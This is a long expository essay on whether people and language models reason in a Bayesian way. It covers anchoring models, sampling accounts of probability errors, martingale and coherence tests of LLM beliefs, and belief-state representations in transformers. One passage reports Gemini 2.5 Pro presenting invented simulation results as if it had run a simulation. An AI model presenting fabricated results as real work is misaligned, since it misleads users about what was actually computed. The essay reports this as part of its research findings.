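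One proposed explanation is that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their guess towards a typical strength. A Bayesian with a noisy sense of strength would do this too, much as people asked to reproduce distances shift their answers towards the session's average. But many non-Bayesian rules that shift guesses towards a typical strength would produce the same result.

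The same pattern appears outside card-deck experiments. When 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning, they overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues also studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't know the correct probabilities in these markets, so they tested whether prices had a property that Bayesian beliefs have. If a Bayesian's prior is accurate, the squared changes in a belief p add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p). For a belief that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, that total should average 0.25. A price that swings between 50% and 60% adds 0.01 to the total with each swing but gets no closer to certainty. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news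 was weak. In the last two weeks of an option's life, they moved by the right amount or too little.

Signal strength can't be the only factor. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information for two tasks. People underreacted when inferring a hidden state and overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. A Bayesian would derive the forecast from their beliefs about the hidden state, so it is harder to explain this gap by saying that people misjudged the signal. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) trace both kinds of error to limited attention combined with imprecise processing.

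### Stated and unstated probabilities

Rescorla thinks errors in explicit probability judgements are weak evidence about whether the mind is Bayesian. Someone who does badly at probability problems may still carry out Bayesian inference without being able to put it into words, just as a student who does badly in a logic class may still reason deductively.

This is a good reply to the taxi problem, which partly tests arithmetic. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that many more people solve similar problems when the information is given as counts, such as "12 of the 15" and "17 of the 85", rather than percentages. The evidence is the same either way, so at least some of the errors come from handling percentages.

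The reply is less convincing for betting markets, where traders act on their beliefs and nobody asks them to state a probability (although prices also reflect attitudes to risk). Anchoring also affects estimates of ordinary quantities. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (Levy 2023) describes a conjunction fallacy in intuitive physics, where Bayesian modellers think people run mental simulations. In a 2020 experiment by Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, people rated some combinations of physical events as more probable than one of the events alone. For example, someone might judge that a tower is more likely to collapse with its red bricks landing in front of its blue ones than to collapse at all.

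Rescorla's reply also limits the Bayesian view. If people have accurate probabilities that guide their hand movements but can't use them to answer questions, those probabilities fail the test of coherence across questions. Rescorla accepts that perception might turn out to be close to Bayesian while high-level decision-making is not.

### Anchoring as a short chain of samples

Other defenders say that we should expect the errors from a mind that approximates Bayesian inference with very few samples. Lieder and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to anchoring in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They use a version of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method that explores a distribution in small random steps.

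For example, suppose the wheel has stopped at 65, and a person thinks 30% is the most probable share of United Nations members that are African countries. The person also thinks the probability halves with every 5 points away from 30%.

1. The person starts with 65% as a provisional estimate.
2. They consider a change of 5 points, up or down with equal chance.
3. If the new value is more probable, they adopt it. If it is half as probable, they adopt it half the time.
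4. They repeat this from the current value until they stop, then report the value they have reached.

Half of the proposed changes are downward, and the person accepts all of these. The other half are upward, and the person accepts half of them. On average the estimate falls by 1.25 points a round, so after four rounds it averages 60%. If the wheel had stopped at 10, the average would be 15%. After several hundred rounds the average would be close to 30% from either starting point.

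Each round takes time, so Lieder and his co-authors assume that people choose the number of rounds that best balances time against error. They calculate that this number is very small. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) had already found, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, that such a chain can support reasonably accurate decisions long before the effect of its starting point disappears.

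The model explains why anchoring is stronger when people are less sure of the answer. If each 5 points away from 30% reduced the probability by only a tenth, the estimate would move by just 0.25 points a round. The model also predicts that people adjust less when delay has serious consequences and more when errors do. In earlier experiments, paying people for accuracy reduced the bias when they had come up with the anchor themselves (as Americans do when they estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 212°F), but usually not when the experimenter supplied it. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) then ran two experiments in which adjustment changed as predicted for both kinds of anchor.

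This is good evidence that people trade accuracy against time. It is weaker evidence for this particular chain, because many other methods of gradual adjustment would also improve with effort. The model also depends on the assumption that people start from a number they know to be random.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues apply sampling to probability judgements. In their model, a person who wants to know the chance of an event remembers or imagines N cases and counts the number, k, in which it happens. Reporting k/N would give 0% or 100% after a single case, so the person combines the count with a general prior about probabilities and reports:

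(k + β) / (N + 2β)

The number β sets the strength of the prior. With β = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, applied to remembered or imagined cases.

Suppose someone is about to throw a ball at a coconut on a stand. They imagine one throw, in which the ball hits the coconut and knocks it off. With β = 1, they give a probability of 2/3 to hitting the coconut, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. The estimates are incoherent because the person applies the same prior separately to each question. Zhu and his co-authors argue that the adjustment is still worthwhile, because with few samples the adjusted estimates are usually more accurate.

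If the person's underlying probability for an event is P, the average estimate is:

N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β)

This is always closer to 50% than P is, which is a form of conservatism. The model explains the conjunction fallacy by assuming that people can draw fewer samples for conjunctions, which take more work to check. Suppose the underlying probability is 5% that Linda is a bank teller and 4% that she is a feminist bank teller. With β = 1, the average estimate is 12.5% for bank teller from ten samples and 19% for feminist bank teller from four.

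Sampling also explains some behaviour outside probability judgement. If one of two responses is correct 70% of the time, people often choose it on about 70% of trials, although always choosing it would be better. Someone who imagines one outcome and responds accordingly would choose at this rate. Someone who imagines three and follows the majority would choose the better response 78% of the time. People choose it more often when the rewards are larger.

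### Noisy memories

Zhu and colleagues describe a model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts (2014) that does not use a prior. In this model, people recall cases and report the proportion in which the event happened, but they misread each case with probability d. Their average estimate is then (1 − 2d) × P + d, which equals the Bayesian sampler's average when d = β/(N + 2β).

Costello and Watts noticed that noise of this kind should cancel out in some combinations of estimates. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

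P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If the noise is equal for all four estimates, it adds the same constant d to each. Two estimates are added and two subtracted, so the constants cancel. The noise also rescales the sum, but the sum is zero without noise, so rescaling doesn't change it. The average should therefore be zero, and in experiments it was. Combinations with more additions than subtractions deviated from zero in the direction the model predicts.

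This result is some of the best evidence that an orderly system lies behind people's incoherent answers. It is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference, because proportions in a set of remembered cases obey the probability axioms automatically. A person who only counts memories would pass the same test without having a prior or updating anything.

The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so a frosty day has an 80% chance of being icy. In the noise model, people recall many days that were neither and misread some of them as frosty, which lowers their estimate. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine only frosty days. If d is 1/12, the average answer is 46% in the noise model and 75% in the Bayesian sampler. Zhu and colleagues chose pairs of weather words like these to tell the models apart. In two experiments,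 the Bayesian sampler predicted people's average answers better. Which model better predicted the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed people drew.

Neither model explains the taxi problem if people start from the correct posterior of 41%, because both move the average towards 50% but never past it. A chain of small adjustments that started at the witness's 80% and stopped early could end near 80%, but so many people say exactly 80% that they are probably just repeating the witness's reliability. The models also don't explain the overreaction to weak evidence. When the correct answer is 52%, both predict an average below 52%, but people gave answers above it. Zhu and his co-authors intend their model mainly for simple estimates, so this may only limit its scope.

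### Whether approximating Bayes is enough

Levy argues that even if sampling models succeed completely, they can't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards. Those standards require exact agreement with Bayes' rule, so a mind that commits the conjunction fallacy doesn't meet them, whatever causes the error.

He also doubts that such a mind approximates Bayes' rule at all. Physicists usually call a method an approximation when someone uses it deliberately to save effort, or when it gets as close as they like to the right answer under known conditions. People don't usually intend to approximate anything, and one well-known model of how they judge whether a tower of blocks will fall assumes "only one or a few samples", far fewer than a physicist would accept. Some researchers reply that people make rational use of limited time and effort. Levy answers that this changes the subject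 from what we should believe to how we should use our resources.

Levy is right about rationality, but the process claim can still be true. Someone who runs four rounds of a chain is carrying out steps of a Bayesian method, even if they stop far from the posterior. In that case the process claim would be true and the behavioural claim false, which is the reverse of how we would ordinarily describe the two counters. We would still need a reason to call the process Bayesian, and the obvious one is that the answers would approach the posterior with more rounds.

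### How researchers fit and defend the models

Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, object to a common way of arguing for Bayesian models. A researcher takes an error people are known to make and adjusts a Bayesian model until it fits. The researcher then says that the data don't favour either this model or an older one, and prefers the Bayesian model because it describes people as rational. But fitting known results is weak evidence, especially if the older model predicted them. And that people ought to reason in some way is no evidence that they do.

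One example is a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only E and 7 could break the rule, but people usually choose E and 2. A Bayesian model reproduces this preference under two assumptions that are not stated in the puzzle: the cards come from a larger deck, and people assume that vowels and even numbers are rare, with probabilities of, say, 22% and 27%.

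Crupi and Calzavarini extend the objection to models based on limited resources. It partly applies to the Bayesian sampler, because the assumption of fewer samples for conjunctions is there partly to produce the conjunction fallacy. But the weather experiments went beyond fitting old data by testing a prediction that distinguished the model from its rival.

They favour a Bayesian model in which people confuse how probable a statement is with how strongly the evidence supports it. Linda's description supports her being a feminist, so adding "feminist" makes the statement seem more probable. Experiments confirmed the model's prediction that "bank teller and feminist" would produce more errors than "bank teller and owns a pair of black shoes", even when people think Linda is more likely to own the shoes than to be a feminist.

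### Results that would count against sampling

The black shoes example is a problem for the simplest sampling account. If Linda is more likely to be a bank teller with black shoes than a feminist bank teller, people who draw unbiased samples should make more errors with the shoes example than with the feminist one. A defender could say that the description makes feminist bank tellers easier to imagine, just as the letters "ing" make words easier to think of. Researchers would have to measure that ease separately to avoid fitting the model after the fact.

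Crupi and Calzavarini also point to double conjunction fallacies, in which people rate a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts. The Bayesian sampler can produce some of these, so their claim that no competing account can anticipate them seems too strong. If two events each have an underlying probability of 5%, and 4% together, the sample sizes used for Linda give average estimates of 12.5% for each and 19% for both together. But the model can't produce this pattern when either part has an underlying probability above 50%. Taking fewer samples for the conjunction moves its average estimate closer to 50%, which can't lift it above the average for that part. If people's average ratings repeatedly showed the fallacy in such cases, that would count against the model, unless there was independent evidence that their samples were biased.

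Another test is to give people more time or larger rewards. If they respond by drawing more samples, their estimates should move away from 50% towards their underlying probabilities, and repeated answers to the same question should vary less (except with the very smallest samples). If the answers became more consistent but stayed just as biased, the bias would need a different explanation. If anchoring comes from a short chain of samples, estimates should be too close to the starting number. But researchers at the University of Warwick reported in 2022 that judgements can also move away from such a number (repulsion), so a short chain can't be the whole explanation.

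## Tests of the beliefs that language models state

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. Researchers can often read these probabilities directly, whereas they have to infer a person's predictions from behaviour. They can also ask a model to state a probability in words, and repeat the question many times without the model remembering its earlier answers.

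### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt (the text that a user supplies), without any change to the network. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose a prompt reads "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Turkey:". The examples fit two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city, so a Bayesian reasoner would divide its probability between Ankara and Istanbul. If the prompt also included "Australia: Canberra", the reasoner would rule out largest cities and expect Ankara.

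In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. As *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains, the model infers a latent concept from the examples and uses it to predict what comes next under this proposal.

The way models learn gives some reason to expect this. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can predict the next token by extracting the relevant statistics from the earlier text. But the device with two counters also extracts them for coin tosses, so good predictions alone support only the behavioural claim.

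### The martingale test

Because a Bayesian's prior equals the average of the possible posteriors, a Bayesian can't expect its own forecast to move in a particular direction. Suppose a reasoner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen one head. It gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If that toss lands heads, its forecast will rise to 3/4, and if it lands tails, it will fall to 1/2. The weighted average of these equals the present forecast:

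2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property to test language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. The model might predict the result for patient 51 straight away, or invent results for patients 52 to 100 first. Under the martingale property, the prediction for patient 51 should be the same on average either way, because the invented results contain no new information.

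The test applies when the order of the data doesn't matter, as with tosses of one coin. De Finetti's theorem shows that if a predictor gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, whatever the sequence's length, its predictions match those of some Bayesian with a prior over a hidden parameter. Any such predictor has the martingale property, but failing the test is more informative than passing it because some other predictors have the property too. For example, a forecaster that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome has it, although it gives recent tosses more weight than old ones.

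Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin tosses, the models generated 25 more. Most stayed within the range that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would produce, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 more, they left that range more often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short written records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

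Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That is right if "Bayesian" means exact inference, but small errors add up when a model keeps predicting from its own output. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 tosses. They make a similar point, and allowed for some error by comparing the models with samples from a real Bayesian model.

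### What sensitivity to order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests but argue that the failures may make the models' predictions only slightly worse. They measure this effect in bits of log loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens.

Suppose the right forecast is 2/3, and a model's forecast is 60% for half the possible orderings of the same tosses and 73.3% for the other half. Its average forecast is right, but its expected log loss on any one ordering is about 0.015 bits higher than a Bayesian's. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average extra loss from using one ordering is always the sum of the error in the averaged forecast and a loss due to variation between orderings. In this example the averaged forecast has no error, so all the extra loss comes from the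 variation.

Researchers tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on random strings of 0s and 1s. After 256 symbols, the smaller model's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian forecaster's, and the larger model's was 0.011 bits higher. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian's than to those of a forecaster that uses the observed frequency of each symbol, especially after few examples.

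These losses are small for many purposes, but not negligible. If a coin is fair, saying 42% instead of 50% adds 0.020 bits to a forecaster's expected loss, and 256 tosses are enough for a Bayesian to do much better. The comparison with the frequency rule is good evidence that the models reserve some probability for symbols they haven't seen yet, as Laplace's rule does. It doesn't show that they have a prior, since the two counters also reserve some. Chlon and colleagues say their experiments aren't meant to show that the models literally sample from a posterior.

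In a test closer to ordinary use, Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one list, and tracked the probability it gave to each option. The probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when they started the list with answers the model had given independently. Further training (fine-tuning) that penalized drift also reduced it.

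Kim and colleagues note that settling down is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They suggest that the model gets information about its own uncertainty from its earlier answers. This seems plausible, but a model that only copied the proportions in its own list would also settle down.

### Asking in separate conversations

Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B for the probabilities of future events, and looked for answers that a bookie could exploit with a Dutch book. They used ten scenarios for each of three requirements:

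- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Gemini gave a 50% chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to someone else winning.
- Passing a higher threshold should not be more probable than passing a lower one. Gemini gave a 60% chance to Russia controlling at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but 80% to its controlling at least 75%.
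- An event should have the same probability however the question describes it. Gemini gave a 3% chance to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% to the death toll reaching "four figures".

When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the models violated the requirements in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. It also fell sharply for Qwen.

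The first result partly reflects a strict standard, because the researchers counted any discrepancy, however small. The models chose their answers partly at random, so a model could give inconsistent answers even to the same question. A few of the paired questions also differ slightly in meaning, such as whether courts will "block" or "strike down" a rule. But some discrepancies are large. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not.

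The improvement within a conversation is easy to explain, because a model that can see it has said 35% can get the next answer by subtraction. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation that keeps their answers consistent across separate conversations. An experiment in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* supports this suggestion. Models had to pick a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and their targets shifted from turn to turn.

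So there may be no single probability distribution to attribute to a model, which also complicates attributing concepts to it. We might instead attribute a distribution to the model in a particular conversation. Or we might average its answers over many conversations and wordings, hoping that the noise cancels as it does in some combinations of people's estimates. Filbry and colleagues recorded only whether answers conflicted, so their results don't show whether such averages would be coherent.

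A model's stated beliefs can break the probability axioms and still be sincere, in the sense that the model acts on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) therefore treats coherence and sincerity as separate questions. A model can also state coherent beliefs that it doesn't act on. *BASIL* (2025), which studies how models update when users press a view on them, explicitly avoids assuming that stated probabilities correspond to anything inside the model.

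### Comparing updates with a model's own assumptions

To check an update against Bayes' rule, researchers need a prior and a likelihood, and they can get both from the model. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) did this with models from five families, all trained only to predict text. Larger and more capable models updated more consistently with their own likelihoods. But the measure is a correlation, so it ignores the overall size of the updates. A model that always moved its log odds by a third of the right amount, roughly as people did in Edwards's poker chip experiments, would get a perfect score.

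A match with Bayes' rule tells us little about how a model weighs evidence if the model gives that evidence zero probability under one of two hypotheses, because the other hypothesis is then certain whatever the prior. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Claude model, like people, gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one of its studies, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, which means that the model had given the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis.

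Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, but those that looked like learned heuristics often did better on the task.

Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions are wrong. For example, suppose a fever is nine times as likely with flu as with a cold, but a model's estimate is only twice as likely. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 67% chance of flu using the model's estimate, when the right answer is 90%. If the model answers 85% when asked directly, that answer is inconsistent with its estimate but more accurate. The direct answer may draw on knowledge that the model's stated likelihoods leave out. We therefore can't tell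 from such an inconsistency which of the model's answers to treat as its real belief.

Some departures from Bayesian updating are harder to defend. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but the order of the evidence affected them. The probability they gave to a conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in games with hidden information, where they also seem to get worse as an interaction goes on.

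*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied a form of the martingale test to reasoning models as they chose experiments. It also compared the movement in the models' beliefs with the reduction in their uncertainty, as Augenblick and his co-authors did with market prices. The models seem to have discarded most of their prior beliefs after the first batch of results.

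### Updating with and without written reasoning

The other approach is to give the model the prior and the likelihood. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins so that models couldn't rely on anything they had read. In a small example, four proteins are equally probable, and a measurement of one attribute gives −1.47. Two of the proteins almost never produce such a value. For a third, Xylocorein, the attribute follows a bell curve with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, so the likelihood is 0.354. For the fourth, Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance 0.81, so the likelihood is 0.012. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or about 97%.

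When Gemma 4 31B had to answer immediately, it gave 64%, the same kind of underestimate that people made in Edwards's problem. When it could write out its reasoning first, it listed the hypotheses, worked out each likelihood, applied Bayes' rule and got 97%.

In the full test, each world had eight proteins and six possible experiments. The researchers also had models play twenty questions about animals, and compared the models' beliefs with those implied by the models' own answers about each animal. They tested five models without written reasoning: Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.6 35B, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4. All five soon diverged from the correct posterior in both tasks. A Bayesian program that chose its own experiments ended up giving the true answer at least 30 percentage points more probability than the models did.

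When they reasoned in writing, the three newer models were almost exact on the proteins. Their remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space before they finished. They also improved at twenty questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder version had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw that it needed to simulate many random cases, but it had no way to run a simulation and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the signs of the attributes and wrongly ruled out two proteins. When they let it run Python code, it wrote a correct program for a sampling approximation, with a million samples for each protein. In one example, its answers were:

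| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning without simulation | Reasoning and code | Correct posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

### Models and people on the same task

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 46 people who each played 100 games. In each game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three are equally likely to show either colour. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then guess which one is biased. A Bayesian multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, each time it shows red and divides them by 5 each time it shows green,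 so one green nearly cancels three reds.

People found the right button in about 61% of games, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. The best quarter of people did about 7 percentage points better. The researchers calculated how often each player would have succeeded by making the Bayesian choice from the evidence they had collected, to separate how well players used evidence from how well they gathered it. Written reasoning made models much better at using evidence, and some models matched or beat people at this. It helped much less with choosing which buttons to press.

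The researchers also fitted a model of the players' decisions. It suggests that with little reasoning, some language models forgot early evidence and others gave it too much weight, while the best reasoners weighted all the evidence about equally. But the fitted model starts from Bayesian updating and adds distortions such as forgetting, so a good fit is better evidence of how far players depart from Bayes' rule than of whether they use it.

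### Stronger models in late 2026

The strongest results come from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which tested newer models on 2,976 problems. In each problem, two sources made three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Every report was 65% reliable, but reports from the same source could share errors. With a prior of 50%, three yes reports from one source should raise the probability to 86% if their errors are independent, to 74% if the correlation between the errors is 0.3, and to only 65% if the reports are copies.

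The prompt supplied all the numbers needed to calculate the posterior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both using low reasoning effort and no tools, came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in 2,974 and 2,975 problems, respectively. Two smaller models with their reasoning modes switched off did much worse. GPT-6 Luna repeated the prior in about half its answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies almost as if they were three independent reports.

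Haiku could still write some working before its answer. On a subset of 998 problems, it was within 0.1 points of the exact posterior 375 times. When the researchers told it to write only the answer, the count fell to 75. They ran the two versions at different times, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop, but the result fits what Filbry and colleagues found.

### Ability and default

When a model writes out a prior and a likelihood, multiplies them and reports the result, it carries out the steps of Bayes' rule. The writing also seems to help it reach the answer, since Gemma got the protein problem badly wrong without it. On that problem, this supports the process claim for the model together with its written working. Researchers could test the claim further by changing a number in the working and checking whether the answer changes to match.

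But it is weak evidence of how the model updates when it isn't doing a calculation. A person who can apply Bayes' rule to the taxi problem on paper may still neglect base rates in conversation. To learn how a model updates by default, we need tasks that don't state the numbers, such as the persuasion games, where the order of the evidence still affected strong models.

Shao and colleagues also tested the models with a description in words of how much the reports depended on each other, withholding the exact figures. Opus then matched the full-information posterior in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. The misses aren't necessarily mistakes, because the models lacked the figures needed to calculate that posterior. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight when the description implied more dependence, as a Bayesian would.

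Shao and colleagues also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source, which discards useful evidence unless the later reports are copies. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 2,976 problems, and their answers got worse on average whenever the reports were at least partly independent. At least in problems like these, the two models apply whichever rule the prompt calls for, even if it is worse than Bayes' rule.

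## What has been found inside neural networks

When a language model writes out a calculation with Bayes' rule, readers can check the steps. Researchers who want to learn how a network weighs evidence when it doesn't write out its steps have to study its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Researchers can't check a network's probabilities on ordinary text, because nobody can calculate the correct posterior for the next word of a novel. They also can't easily rule out that the network has memorized its answers. Many therefore train small networks from scratch on artificial problems whose exact posterior they can calculate. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra call these problems "Bayesian wind tunnels" in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025).

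We have good reason to expect such networks to give Bayesian answers. As with the predictor trained on many coins, a forecaster achieves the lowest average log loss by starting with a prior that matches the mix of problems in training and updating by Bayes' rule. This is true for any kind of network, but it doesn't show whether a particular network can reach that optimum, or how.

### Early work on recurrent networks

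Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They used 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In one type of task, each episode used a new coin with a bias drawn from a known prior, and the network predicted 20 tosses one at a time. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from a Bayesian agent.

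The researchers then compared the networks' memories with the Bayesian's state, which for a coin need only contain the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a second network to translate between the two. Translating a network's memory into the Bayesian's state worked well, and the translated state gave nearly the same predictions. The reverse translation was less accurate, perhaps because a recurrent network stores heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently even though they give the same counts.

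This internal match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in tasks where the network chose between two slot machines, the researchers could recover the Bayesian's state even from untrained networks. They suspect that a large random network keeps a trace of nearly all its inputs, as a written list of them would.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a change to this kind of training. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, the resulting agents were sensitive to risk and to situations where they lacked knowledge. So whether a network ends up Bayesian depends on what its training rewards.

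### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Later work mostly concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. An operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in these lists. One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of three steps: it produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which step comes next, but can work it out from the digits. The observer's belief state is the probability of each step:

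| Digits seen | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is "random" | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After 1, 0 and after 0, 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the belief states differ. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the case of 0, 1, but has a 75% chance of being 1 in the case of 1, 0. An observer who remembered only the forecast for the next digit would therefore predict later digits less accurately.

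We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle with one corner for each step. A corner represents certainty about that step, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. The belief-state geometry is the arrangement of all the points an ideal observer can reach.

For their main experiment, the researchers used a source with three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step the source stays in the same state with probability 90%, and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then produces the current state's letter 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. After seeing A and then B, an ideal observer gives A's state a probability of about 36%, B's state 59% and the third state 5%. After B and then A, the first two probabilities swap. Each set of three probabilities can be plotted as a point, and the points from many longer sequences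 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers trained a small transformer, which kept 64 numbers for each token, to predict the letters without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a probe, a simple model that estimates a quantity from a network's activations. The probe used only weighted sums of the 64 numbers, and its output reproduced the fractal. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method alone did not produce the fractal.

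A second source produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its belief states give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-digit forecasts accounted for only 31%. The transformer was therefore keeping information useful only for predicting later digits. That information was spread over several layers, and the researchers couldn't recover it fully from any one of them.

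This is good evidence of a readable quantity that tracks uncertainty. But Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates.

### Which networks manage which steps

Agarwal and his co-authors compared several kinds of network on harder problems. In one problem, each sequence had a new secret code that paired 20 symbols with 20 others. After a network has seen 12 of the pairs, a new symbol has 8 equally likely partners, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many to memorize.

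In another problem, the network had to track a system with five hidden states. Each sequence had new rules for how the states changed and which symbols they produced, and began with a description of those rules.

According to the paper's abstract, the transformers are accurate to 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, but the detailed results show an average error of 0.003 bits on the secret codes and 0.000075 bits on the hidden states. These are errors in entropy, and two forecasts can be equally uncertain while favouring different outcomes, so the researchers also compared the full distributions, which nearly agreed.

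Agarwal and colleagues divide inference into three component operations. Belief accumulation adds new evidence to a belief about something fixed, such as the code. Belief transport carries a belief forward when the hidden thing itself may have changed. Random-access binding retrieves an earlier item by its content, and the researchers tested it by showing pairs of symbols and then asking for the partner of one of them. In a separate comparison of four kinds of network, the results were:

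| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recalling pairs: correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, a newer recurrent design | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | 0.009 | 0.41 | 0.5% |
| Plain network without attention or memory | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The secret code is a weaker test of Bayesian inference than it looks, because a device could match the Bayesian exactly without considering a single complete code. It would only have to cross out each partner as it appeared and spread the probability evenly over the rest. Such a device would be much like the one with two counters. The hidden-state task is harder to solve with such a trick, because the network has to combine uncertain evidence with rules it has only just received. The paper is inconsistent about whether the networks learned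 to predict the next symbol in this task or the hidden state itself. If they learned to predict the state, it is less surprising that they tracked it.

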